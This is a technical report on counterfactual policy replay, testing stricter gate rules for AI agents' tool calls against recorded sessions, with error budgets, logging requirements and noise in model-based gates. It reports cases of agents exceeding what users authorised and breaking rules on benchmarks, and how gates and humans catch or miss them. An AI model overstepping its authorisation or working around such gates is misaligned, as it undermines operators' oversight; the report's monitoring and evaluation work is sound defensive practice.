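# Counterfactual policy replay: testing a proposed safety policy on recorded AI agent sessions

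## Agent sessions, policies and error budgets

Counterfactual policy replay tests a new rule for an AI agent before the rule takes effect. An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can look up an order, send an email or issue a refund as well as write text. Operators can enforce rules on the model's use of those tools, and the rules in force are the agent's policy. A session is one run of the agent on one task, from the request to the final result. To test a stricter policy, the operator applies it to records of completed sessions to see which actions it would have blocked.

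An operator considering a stricter rule needs to know how much harm it may prevent and how much legitimate work it will stop. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for both from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode adds a gate, meaning software that checks each proposed action before it runs. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the gate blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, it let 17% through. The gate has two stages, a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Using only the filter would therefore have caught about five more bad actions in that small sample, but it would have wrongly blocked about twenty times as many harmless calls.

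A rate per action is still a poor guide to lost work, because people care about finished tasks. Anthropic says a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks would be a serious problem on long tasks if each one ended the session. If wrong blocks occurred independently at that rate, a session of 50 harmless calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one. Real blocks probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would lower the share of sessions they affect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how an event that is rare per action can be fairly common per session. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial. That figure includes both correct and mistaken denials and comes from different users, so neither rate should be derived from the other.

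A blocked action does not always mean a failed task, either. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a work on training agents to follow rules, measured two trained models under attack with the gate off and then on. For the first model, the gate refused at least one call in 29.1% of runs. Successful attacks fell from 5.2% to zero, and useful task completion fell from 41.0% to 37.8%. For the second model, the gate refused at least one call in only 8.8% of runs, but completion fell slightly more, from 40.0% to 36.0%. The gate also had little to prevent, since attacks on this model had succeeded only 0.4% of the time without it. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, an operator who knew only the share of runs with a refusal would have guessed wrong about which model lost more work.

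### The agent loop and the gate

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and everything that has happened so far, then proposes a tool call, which is a tool name and its arguments. The gate applies the policy to that call and returns a verdict of allow, block or ask a person. If the verdict is allow, the tool runs and its result returns to the model as new text, which the model uses to make its next proposal. The loop ends when the model delivers a final answer or something stops it. The trace is the ordered record of the model's outputs, the calls, their arguments, the results and the verdicts.

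The *policy integration* guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS) contains a test call to a refund tool with three arguments: order number 12346, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a matching rule, written in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation rules. The rule lets a single named user process refunds if `context.input.amount < 500`. The gate blocks the call because 750 is not less than 500.

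AWS describes the limit in that rule as $500 or less, but the code requires an amount below 500, so a customer who is owed exactly $500 gets nothing. A reviewer could easily miss this. A shop whose best-selling product costs $500 would see it immediately after running the rule on last month's refunds, which is a good reason to test the code that will actually run instead of relying on its description.

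The effect of a block on the session depends on the software around the gate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds gates to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its mechanism is typical. The gate intercepts each proposed call, and if it rejects one, the tool's code never runs and the booking data stay unchanged. The model then receives a refusal instead of a result. In Anthropic's design, the refusal is returned as a tool result with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the model and turns to a human, or ends the process if no human is available. Other operators may prefer to end the session at the first block. These two choices are continue-after-block and stop-on-block, and the same rule can cause the agent to lose very different amounts of work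 under each.

Real gates often have a longer list of verdicts. Microsoft's post introducing its Agent Control Specification, an open format for such rules, uses allow, warn, deny and escalate. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for safety and refusals in agents, distinguishes nine responses, including narrowing a request to the part that the policy permits and rolling back an earlier change. Asking a person is less cautious than it looks, because people tire of being asked. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product in an artificial setting, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

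A gate can also sit at other places in the loop. Microsoft's specification has eight, including just before and just after each model call and each tool call. The check just before a tool runs matters most for policy replay, because a block there can still prevent the action. Some rules at that point, such as the refund limit, need only the call itself. Others depend on what came earlier. In Microsoft's example, a credential for the chat service Slack is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

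In this report, "policy" means the rules that determine whether an agent's chosen action may go ahead. In statistics and reinforcement learning, the word usually means the agent's way of choosing actions.

### Three meanings of replay

Software documentation uses "replay" for at least three different operations, and they answer different questions.

Policy replay applies a proposed policy to recorded actions without running the agent or its tools again. Access control has had similar tools for some time. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* re-evaluates up to 90 days of past access attempts under the current and proposed rules and lists the differences. For agents, the small open-source library ai-tool-guard can run a recorded production trace through a new policy to find the calls it would have blocked. According to its *simulation testing* page, no tools execute during this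 process. Nomotic's vendor documentation, *Counterfactual Behavioral Replay*, gives a sample in which tighter thresholds change the verdicts on 23 of a claims-processing agent's 847 recorded actions, making 18 stricter and 5 looser. Replay takes little compute and cannot hurt a customer, but the count alone doesn't show how many claims, if any, the 18 blocked actions would have ruined.

Re-execution restores a session at a recorded point and lets the agent carry on from there under changed conditions. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of how to diagnose agent failures, does this in four steps:

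1. Restore the environment to its state just before a chosen step.
2. Execute a replacement action in place of the recorded one.
3. Add the result to the agent's context.
4. Let the same model, with the same settings, continue on its own until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps.

*BLINDSPOT* defines a counterfactual branch as one that shares its history and a snapshot of the environment with the observed session up to the decision point, and differs only in the intervention from there on. Comparing the branch with the observed session is therefore more informative than comparing two separate runs of an agent, which could differ for many other reasons.

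Re-execution can show whether the agent would have found another way to finish the task, but it also brings back the risks of a live run. ZenML has a tool that re-runs whole agent sessions, and its *replay and overrides* documentation warns that under the default setting, a replayed call to `refund_payment` refunds the card again. Anyone who re-executes sessions with side effects needs recorded or made-up tool results, or a copy of the environment where no real money moves.

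Reproduction repeats a past run without changing anything, usually so that an engineer can find a bug or confirm that an environment behaves as it did before. *ReplayRCA* reproduces a run before any intervention, executing every recorded action again and checking that each observation matches the original byte for byte. Without this check, a difference in outcome could come from a faulty restoration.

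These operations are easy to confuse. The airline benchmark in *Reason Less, Verify More* scores an agent by repeating its recorded actions in a fresh environment without the gate. A call that the gate blocked in the original session could therefore go through during scoring and create a mismatch that never existed in that session. The fix was to remove rejected calls from the history before scoring. Any replay must likewise distinguish the actions an agent proposed from those that were carried out.

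### Objectives and error budgets

To say whether the lost work is tolerable, the operator needs a measure of how much failure is acceptable in the first place. Site reliability engineering, the discipline that Google developed for running large software services, has a standard one. Google's *Implementing SLOs* builds it from a ratio, the service-level indicator:

indicator = good events / all events

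A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that indicator over a period, such as 99% of sessions succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is whatever the objective leaves over:

error budget = 100% − objective

In Google's example, a service has an objective of 99.9% and receives 3 million requests in four weeks. Its error budget is 0.1% of those requests, or 3,000 errors, so a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes an objective from a service-level agreement, which is a contract with users that attaches consequences, often financial, to missing a target. Missing an internal objective doesn't breach a contract, but it should change what the team does next.

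An error budget allows for some failures, and Google argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target. Each additional nine, from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, costs more than the last and is worth less to users. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that users hardly notice the improvement because less reliable parts, such as the phone network, dominate their experience. New features and patches are also the largest source of outages, so a service that was never allowed to fail might never be changed. A new safety rule is a change too, and the operator can count the failures it causes against the error budget.

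Error budgets carry over to agents fairly easily. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, sets a default objective of 99.5% successful tasks over 30 days. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and other reliability engineers at Google, describes a risk check on each action an agent proposes in production. The check uses the state of the error budget as one of its inputs.

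A "good" agent session is harder to define than a good web request. A web server returns a status code that a program can count, but an agent session has no such code. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the shop does not owe, and the agent declines. The customer leaves unhappy, but the session went as it should. Counting it as a failure would make every strict rule look harmful, while counting every polite refusal as a success would make every strict rule look harmless. The operator therefore has to define a good session before running a replay, or the choice of definition will determine the result.

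Even a well-defined error budget measures only the legitimate work that a rule stops. Operators need to measure the harm that the rule prevents separately, since a rule that blocks large frauds may justify using much of the budget.

### An invented example: the support agent

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists an agent offering a refund it shouldn't as a typical risk, so a refund rule is a realistic policy to test. The following figures for a customer-support agent are invented.

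| Item | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Period | 30 days |
| Sessions | 10,000 |
| Tool calls | 80,000 |
| Objective | 99% of sessions succeed |
| Recorded failures | 60 sessions |
| Proposed change | Block refunds above a set amount |

The live policy is the one in force during those 30 days, and the candidate policy is the proposed one. In this invented case, the objective allows 100 failed sessions, and 60 have failed. The live policy therefore meets the objective, and the operator wants to know whether the refund limit would add more than the 40 failures still allowed.

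The replay should produce three outputs. The number of actions blocked is how many of the 80,000 invented tool calls the live policy allowed but the candidate policy would block. The number of sessions failed is an estimate of how many of the 10,000 invented sessions would have missed an acceptable result because of those blocks. The budget spent is those extra failures as a share of the 100 that the objective permits. The operator can count the blocked actions from the records if the records are complete. Estimating the failed sessions requires assumptions about what the agent and the customer would have done after a refusal, and the budget figure depends on the same assumptions.

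## What a session record must contain

In a replay, the gate has only the session record and can't look up other information that a rule requires, as it could in a live session. *Replay Engine Model*, the vendor CapFence Labs' documentation of its own tool, gives the example of a payment of 5,000. The old policy sends any payment above 1,000 to a person for approval, and the new one denies any above 2,500, so the verdict changes from asking for approval to blocking. If the operator had turned off storage of the payment details, the record would lack the amount and the replay could apply neither threshold.

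Here is an invented record of one call by the support agent. It contains the fields needed to replay a refund limit, plus several that only other rules would use.

```json
{
  "session": "s-04417",
  "step": 6,
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:32:07Z",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "tool_version": "3.2",
  "args": {"order": "A-1882", "amount": 620, "currency": "USD"},
  "user": "customer-2093",
  "permissions": ["orders:read", "refunds:write"],
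  "state_before": {"refunded_today": 0, "read_private_data": true},
  "outside_facts": {"parcel_status": "delivered"},
  "live_policy": "refunds-v7",
  "live_verdict": "allow",
  "result": "refund issued"
}
```

A separate entry at the end of the session would give its final outcome.

### The fields, and what fails without them

The gate uses the tool name to select which rules apply, and the arguments usually determine the verdict. Many logs record the name but not the arguments. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data it returned. The paper separately measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of required fields that are kept for each recorded action. A log can score 100% on the first measure and still be useless for testing a refund limit if it omits the refund amounts.

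A record that follows a standard may still lack information that replay needs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, discusses a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields for agents include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An operator who kept only those fields could replay a ban on all email, but not a ban on email to outsiders.

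The meaning of an argument can also change with the tool's version. If a refund tool switches from dollars to cents halfway through the month, a replay that doesn't account for the switch will treat a $6 refund, recorded as 600, as $600 and block it under a $500 limit.

A session record must include users' identities and permissions whenever a rule treats users differently or requires someone's approval. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm wants a person to approve every outside email with an attachment, and a central server issues the permission. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the server has no matching permission. A replay that used only the agent's log might count the confirmation as an approval. The record therefore needs to show which system granted an approval as well as who gave it.

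The live policy's verdict on each call separates calls that the candidate policy would newly block from those already blocked. It also helps explain what the agent did next. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. Without the first verdict, the log would show only an ordinary email being sent.

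The policy version identifies the rules behind each verdict, which matters if the operator changed them during the 30 days. *Decision Logs*, from the documentation of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, shows a sample record containing the policy's revision, the input, the result and the time. As a simple check before testing a new policy, the operator can replay the old version and compare its verdicts with the recorded ones. Any difference means that the record lacks something or that the replay software behaves differently from the gate. Matching verdicts don't show that the record is sufficient for the candidate policy, which may use fields that the old one ignored.

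The record must include the session's final outcome so the operator can tell whether a new block would have disrupted a successful session or occurred in one that failed anyway. The outcome doesn't affect any verdict.

### Rules with memory and facts from outside

A replay can misapply a rule that depends on earlier calls even when the record of the current call is complete. Suppose a rule caps refunds at $500 per customer per day, and the agent issues three refunds of $200 to the same customer. The third takes the total to $600, so the rule blocks it. If the record lacks the first refund, the replay counts only $400 and allows the third. The replay makes the same mistake if the refunds took place in three sessions and it starts each session from zero. The operator has to record the running total or replay all the sessions on one timeline.

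A rule against sending outside messages after reading private data depends on the order of the calls. An agent that sends the message before reading the data hasn't broken the rule, but if the log doesn't preserve the order, that agent looks the same as one that read the data and then leaked it. Rate limits also require accurate times, because ten calls in a minute and ten calls in an hour look identical in a list without times.

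Waldrep, in *Capture and Replay*, explains how Pipelock, a security proxy for agents' web requests and tool calls, deals with this. Pipelock replays its records in their original order instead of in parallel batches, so the second request in a session is checked against the history that the first one created. It also runs fidelity checks, which test whether the replay reproduces the conditions of the live decision. (Waldrep calls them fidelity gates, but they check the replay and not the agent.) They flag any replay that departs from the recorded order. Waldrep lists six kinds of check that depend on such history or context:

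- rate limits on web requests
- limits on the amount of data sent
- detection of suspicious chains of tool calls
- the binding of tools to a session
- escalation that adapts to earlier behaviour
- human overrides

Human overrides are the hardest of these to replay because software cannot recompute what a person decided if the record does not include it.

Some checks depend on facts from outside the session. One of Pipelock's checks looks for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a program into contacting an internal machine that outsiders can't reach. The check depends on a hostname's IP address, which can change. If the replay looks up the hostname again and gets a different address, the verdict may change for reasons unrelated to the new policy. Pipelock therefore either uses the recorded address or skips the check and reports it as "stateful, not replayable". Skipping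 the check leaves the operator without that verdict, but a fresh lookup could produce a wrong verdict that looks normal.

A shop has the same problem with its own data. A rule might forbid refunds on parcels still in transit. If the replay looks up last month's parcels in the delivery system today, nearly all will have arrived, and the rule will appear to block almost no refunds.

Open Policy Agent can store the results of outside lookups in the decision log so that a replay can reuse them. But if the stored results make a log entry too large to upload, the software drops them and uploads the rest of the entry. Decisions that relied on more outside data are therefore more likely to lose it.

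### Keeping raw inputs private

Replay needs the raw inputs, which may contain names, addresses and passwords that the operator would rather not keep. Operators often redact these values. Open Policy Agent lets an operator erase or overwrite chosen fields before the log leaves the machine, and it lists the affected fields in the record. During replay, the list shows whether a call's missing amount was erased or was never there.

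Another option is to store a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. A hash can prove that a text hasn't changed, but it is useless for most rules. For example, a rule that limits refunds to 500 can't be checked against the hash of 620. Hashing also protects short values poorly, because anyone can hash every plausible refund amount and look for a match.

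Raucle's *What Would Have Happened?* (2026) describes a design compromise in the company's software, which scans prompts for attacks. The signed audit log contains only the hash of each prompt, while the prompts themselves go into a separate store, indexed by hash and with its own access controls. An operator can send the log to auditors while restricting access to the store. The software joins the two only when someone runs a replay.

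The software hashes the stored prompt again on each lookup. If the result doesn't match, it reports the input as missing instead of using the altered text. The replay output counts these cases under "Missing-input scans". In Raucle's demonstration of three scans, that count is zero. The stricter settings block one prompt that the original settings allowed, raise an alert on another and leave the result for the third unchanged.

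Storing the prompts separately makes the log safer to share, but the prompts are as sensitive as before. Someone still has to decide how long to keep them, and once they are deleted, the hashes left in the log are not enough for a replay.

### When a new rule needs a field nobody recorded

Operators design logs around the rules they have in mind at the time, so a log may lack information that a later rule needs. For example, a new rule might let an agent cancel a ticket only at the ticket owner's request, while the recorded calls contain only the ticket number. Nian and colleagues show formally that if none of the relevant records contains a field that a rule requires, the rule is undecidable on that log, however many events it holds. They treat "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside "comply" and "violate".

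If a session record lacks a fact the policy needs, the best remedy is to find that fact in another system that kept its history, such as a booking database, and join it to the record. If no system has it, the operator can start recording it and run the replay a few weeks later. The operator could also ask the agent.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, did this in a study of symbolic guardrails, which are rules that ordinary program code can check. They wanted to know how often agents without such guardrails broke the rules on three benchmarks. In the airline part of τ²-bench, 6 of the 16 tools lacked an argument that the rules needed. So did 6 of the 8 tools in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks with medical records. Adding the argument to the normal tools might have changed how the agents behaved, so the researchers used a detour:

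1. When the agent calls one of these tools, pause and roll back to just before the call.
2. Ask the model again, this time with a version of the tool that requires the extra argument.
3. If it makes the same call and supplies the argument, check the rule and note the result.
4. Go back to the same point and resume the original run with the original call.

If the model couldn't supply the argument, they labelled the run "unsafe", on the grounds that the agent had too little context for a safety check. If it chose another tool or changed the original arguments, they retried up to five times and then labelled the run "unknown". Hong and colleagues report these rates for agents without guardrails:

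| Benchmark | Model and tools | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5, generic web tools | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5, purpose-built tools | 23.0% | 0.3% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile users | GPT-5, generic web tools | 78.0% | 4.0% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile users | GPT-5, purpose-built tools | 62.0% | 4.0% |

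The third benchmark, for in-car voice assistants, needed no extra arguments. GPT-5 broke a rule in 21% of its tasks there.

The "unsafe" column combines runs where the agent broke a rule with runs where it couldn't supply the missing argument. That may be reasonable for a safety study, but an operator counting blocks should count them separately, because the second kind means data is missing.

The detour is also harder to use on old sessions. Hong and colleagues applied it while the agents were running, when the model and environment were available. An operator with month-old logs would need the same model version and everything the model had seen up to the call, and would be doing a small re-execution instead of a policy replay. The answer would still be weaker evidence than a recorded fact, because a user ID the model supplies on request is only what it would have entered in the form, and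 someone else may have asked for the cancellation.

### Measuring whether records suffice

Before a replay, an operator would like to know whether the logs are good enough. Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, has tried to measure this in two ways.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether a scoring method can determine if the available evidence is enough to answer a question about an agent's decision. It contains 64 synthetic cases, each about a single decision. The cases cover eight kinds of evidence, such as signed delegation tokens and tool firewall logs, and eight kinds of question, including who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. One eighth of the cases have complete evidence. In the rest, a program has damaged the evidence in one of seven known ways, for instance by removing the policy or making the recorded identities conflict. A scoring method overclaims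 if it accepts evidence that lacks something necessary.

Accepting any case with a trace led to overclaims on 75% of the 64 cases, as did accepting any case with a validly formatted record. Accepting any case with a signed ledger entry led to overclaims on 50%. All three of these simple checks led to overclaims in every case with a missing policy, a missing delegation or conflicting identities.

Two stricter checks and Solozobov's own scorer never overclaimed, but his scorer classified individual pieces of evidence correctly only 56.25% of the time. Its accuracy was 25% on what the agent had requested and what the system had allowed or executed. That is a poor result for policy replay, which depends on this information.

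The 75% doesn't estimate how often real logs fall short, because Solozobov chose the mix of damaged cases. A method that accepted everything would have overclaimed on 87.5%. The benchmark tests whether the evidence would support deciding again under a different policy, but it doesn't make those new decisions. Still, it gives good reason to doubt a vendor or colleague who says that replay will work because "we have traces".

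The second attempt is a score for how much of a decision someone could reconstruct. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists the evidence needed for each property of a decision and computes

score = required items present and linked to the decision / required items

For permissions, a session record must contain the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict, and the person or system whose authority the agent used. A record with only the action and the verdict scores 0.5 for permissions. The overall score is the lowest score among the properties that matter to the question, so timestamps can't make up for a missing amount.

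The released software uses a cruder method that scores each of twelve fields 0, 0.5 or 1 and takes the average. High scores in some fields can therefore hide a serious gap in another, which taking the minimum was meant to prevent. For example, two public agent traces both scored 0.458. One had no information about who or what had scored the run, while the other had gaps in its raw messages and tool calls, which would do far more damage to a policy replay. A log from the evaluation tool Inspect scored 0.667, and a record that Solozobov built by hand scored 0.833.

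Solozobov also reports that none of the four traces met the preconditions for a counterfactual replay. His six preconditions are the exact model version, the full context of the decision, control over randomness, a record of what any monitor saw, the permissions and policy in force, and a way to recreate the environment. The software tests only some of them. Most of them concern rerunning the agent, which requires much more than policy replay does. A trace could lack the exact model version and still contain everything needed to test a refund limit. Solozobov ran no replays, so his finding is little help in estimating how many verdicts an operator could have recovered from these traces.

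### Counting the sessions that a replay cannot decide

Almost any real set of logs will leave some sessions undecided, and the operator should report them as a separate count. Leaving them out of the total assumes that they resemble the others, and they often don't. For example, the Open Policy Agent documentation shows a filter that discards every allowed request of a certain kind. Those are the only requests that a stricter policy could newly block, so a replay of the remaining log would find no new blocks. Open Policy Agent can also discard entries when decisions arrive faster than a set rate. The most records are then lost during busy periods, when a candidate rate limit would block the most calls. Redaction tends to remove payment details and personal data, where operators are most likely to want new rules.

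Let N be the number of sessions, B the number with at least one new block and U the number that the replay can't decide. The true share of sessions with a new block lies somewhere in this range:

B / N ≤ share ≤ (B + U) / N

Dropping the undecided sessions gives B / (N − U), a single figure that hides the range of possible rates. In the study by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5's airline runs covered 50 tasks, of which 10 were labeled unsafe and 5 unknown. If the "unsafe" labels are correct, the true unsafe rate was between 20% and 30%, while dropping the unknown runs gives 22%.

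Even a small share of undecided sessions can matter a lot when the error budget is tight. In the invented support-agent example, the objective allows 40 more failures among 10,000 sessions. If the replay left 1% of those sessions undecided, there would be 100 undecided sessions, more than twice the number of additional failures allowed. The operator would have to learn more about them before claiming that the refund limit fits the budget.

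Whether a session is undecided depends on the rule being tested. A session with an erased email address can still be used to test a refund limit. A session with one clear new block belongs in B even if another call has lost its arguments, although the first block may have come earlier than the replay shows. Zhao applies the same logic to claims about agents. One proven exception contradicts a claim that every action met a policy, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every action.

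An action that the software never logged is harder to detect than a missing field because it leaves no visible gap, and Zhao notes that no extra field in the log can reveal it. Zhao's remedy is to compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write, checking each for entries missing from the other. For refunds, that record could be the payment processor's list. If a refund on that list has no matching call in the log, the log is incomplete, and the session that issued the refund, if anyone can identify it, should be counted as undecided.

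## Re-deciding each recorded action and judging the new blocks

Once the records contain what the candidate policy needs, a short program can run the replay, but the resulting counts are easy to misread.

### The algorithm

1. Load one session and put its calls in the order in which the agent proposed them.
2. Rebuild the state at the start of the session, such as the refunds that the customer had already received that day.
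3. Apply the candidate policy to the next call, using the recorded arguments, the current state and any stored outside facts.
4. Compare the new verdict with the live one and note any change. If the record lacks something the rule needs, mark the call as undecided.
5. If this is the first call in the session that the live policy allowed and the candidate would block, mark it as the first block.
6. Update the state with what really happened, then return to step 3 until the session ends.
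7. After the last session, count the newly blocked calls, the sessions with at least one of them, and the undecided sessions.

In the invented session s-04417, the agent refunded $620. A candidate limit of $500 changes the verdict on that refund from allow to block, the first block in the session. The replay still adds $620 to the customer's total because the refund was issued in the recorded session. Later verdicts are less reliable because the rest of the record follows a refund that the candidate policy would have prevented.

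When a rule spans several sessions, this problem can affect later sessions too. Suppose the refund limit applies to a customer's daily total. A morning refund that the candidate policy would have blocked still counts towards the recorded total, so the replay may block an afternoon refund that a live gate would allow. For such a rule, marking the first block for each customer each day makes more sense than marking the first block in each session.

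Replays differ in whether they continue after a block. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a work on building benchmarks and guards for agents, keeps the original call order and stops just before the first blocked call. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, keep counting blocks to the end of each recorded run. On the same records, the first method finds at most one block per session, while the second can find many. Either method is fine as long as the operator says which one produced the block count.

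If the rules changed during the month, the live verdict in step 4 may come from older rules. Uber has this problem when it replays access logs before changing permissions on its internal systems. It therefore runs each access through both the current and the proposed rules and compares the results, rather than using the logged verdicts as the baseline. An agent operator can do the same but should keep the recorded verdict too, since only that verdict shows whether the call really ran.

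Even the verdicts before the first block hold only if the agent behaves as it did in the record. *agent-risk* (2026) found that announcing a gate in the agent's prompt raised the abort rate above the rate predicted by replaying logs without the announcement. If the operator plans to put the refund limit in the agent's instructions as well as in the gate, sessions may differ from the recorded ones starting at the first step.

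### Kinds of verdict change

A new block is only one of the changes that a replay can find.

| Live verdict → candidate verdict | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Allow → block | New protection, or an obstacle to legitimate work | Whether the action should have gone ahead |
| Allow → ask | A person now has to decide | Who would answer, and how well |
| Ask → block | Nobody can approve the action any more | Whether a person had approved it |
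| Ask → allow | Fewer interruptions | Whether a person had refused it |
| Block → allow | A corrected mistake, or a new gap | Why the live policy blocked it |
| Unknown | The record lacks a necessary fact | Whether another system has it |

A change from block to allow is awkward to follow up. The call never ran, so the record contains no result for it.

When a proposed policy changes an action from allow to ask, the result depends on the person answering the prompt, so the change can't simply be counted as half a block. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) put participants through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. In the human-in-the-loop condition, they approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the permission prompts showed them, or 40.3%. Participants who had first written their own rules approved 66.8%, although they saw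 prompts only for actions that their rules had sent to them. An operator will therefore overstate the policy's protection by counting every new prompt as a prevented harm, and understate it by counting every new prompt as an approval.

Existing tools mix these categories in ways that change the totals. Nomotic sorts changes into stricter, looser and lateral, where lateral means the new verdict is as strict as the old one. The summary of its claims-processing example reports the 18 stricter verdicts as a "net effect" of 2.1% newly blocked. The figure isn't net, because it ignores the 5 looser verdicts. Some of the stricter verdicts may also not be blocks, since a change from allow to ask would presumably count as stricter too.

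ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a result list called `blocked` that also contains calls needing approval. Its example for comparing two policies subtracts one total of denials from the other. If each policy denied 50 calls but not the same 50, the difference would be zero and the two would look identical. The tool does return its decisions in the order of the calls, so a user can compare them one by one instead. Rate limiters and injection detectors don't run in the simulation, which makes a policy that relies on them look laxer than it is.

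txfence's *Replay & Backtesting* documents a policy checker for blockchain transactions. Its sample report covers 1,240 log entries, of which 12 are newly rejected, 3 are newly allowed and 3 fail for a different reason than before. The command exits with an error if it finds any new rejection, so an automated test can stop the change. That suits a policy edit that should change nothing. A policy meant to block more will fail the test whenever it blocks anything at all, so the useful part for a stricter rule is txfence's other instruction, to check whether the rejected actions were legitimate.

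The same report should include undecided calls. Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* shows a sample result with one permission labeled "revoked" and two labeled "maybe revoked" because the person running the test couldn't see all the relevant policies and group memberships. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for governing companies' AI systems, would also list the events to which no rule applies, which would show an operator where the candidate policy has gaps.

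### Gates that use a language model

A rule such as "block refunds above $500" always gives the same verdict on the same call, but a gate that uses a language model may give different verdicts, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave one model the same 50 comparisons ten times at temperature zero. On average, 6.4% of verdicts differed between two runs. The model gave the same verdict every time on 40 of the comparisons, and on the other 10 its verdicts differed in about a third of the pairs of runs. The overall winner was the same in every run. Similarly, in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed when the same setup was rerun, but the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

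Both experiments asked models to choose the better of two answers, so the rates may not apply to tool calls. In a task closer to a gate's, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a model judge each of 774 agent runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. A gate's block rate can probably still stay steady while the specific calls it blocks change. Reviewers will work from the list of blocked calls, so a stable block rate isn't enough for them.

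Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that read an agent's trace together with a written safety policy and return "safe" or "unsafe". Identical reruns disagreed in 0.7% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so ordinary traffic should produce less disagreement. They then measured the effect of a change in the policy's wording by subtracting this background noise:

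excess changes = share of verdicts that change under the new policy − share that change on an identical rerun

GPT-5.4-mini changed roughly 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. Before the subtraction, this made it look like the least stable of the four small models in the main test, but only about 1.1% remained afterward, which could be due to chance.

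In a replay, this noise can be larger than the effect of the new rule. Suppose a gate randomly blocks a harmless call in 0.5% of runs. Over the 80,000 calls in the invented example, a single rerun of the *unchanged* policy would produce about 400 new blocks. An operator should therefore run both policies several times on the same calls and treat the changes under the live policy as the baseline.

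Taking a majority vote over those runs would be a mistake, because a live gate usually decides once. If the gate blocks a call in one run out of ten, the replay should record a block probability of 0.1 for it, not an "allow". For a session whose calls have block probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and if the gate's errors are independent:

chance of at least one block = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If each of five calls has a 10% chance of being blocked, the session has a 41% chance of at least one block, although a majority vote would allow all five calls. The estimates for individual calls are still rough, since ten runs without a block are compatible with a chance of up to 26% on that call.

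Rewording a policy can also change verdicts, even when its content stays the same. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the front, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 9.1% of its verdicts beyond the background noise. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model they tested, showed no excess changes from rewording. An operator who adds a refund limit and tidies up the rest of the text at the same time may not be able to tell which edit caused a new block, so it is better to replay the two edits separately.

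Repeated runs cost money, but often only part of the gate needs them. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules first and sends only unresolved or high-risk actions to a large model for a final decision. On a benchmark of 1,220 actions, the model judged 502. A replay of such a gate can run the fixed rules once and repeat only the model's decisions.

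### Blocks per call and blocks per session

In the invented example, the replay finds 240 newly blocked calls in 150 sessions, which is 0.3% of the 80,000 calls and 1.5% of the 10,000 sessions. Neither rate determines the other. The same 240 blocks would affect 2.4% of sessions if each fell in a different session, but only 0.3%, or 30 sessions, if every session had eight calls and the blocks filled whole sessions.

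For the rate per session, the usual approximate 95% interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of sessions)

With a rate of 0.015 and 10,000 sessions, this gives about 1.3% to 1.7%. The replay covered every session from the month, so 150 is that month's exact count. The interval describes the underlying rate, and it helps predict next month's blocks only if the customers and requests are similar.

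The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. One customer might open four sessions about the same expensive order, or a faulty product might bring in dozens of large refund requests in a week. In either case the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

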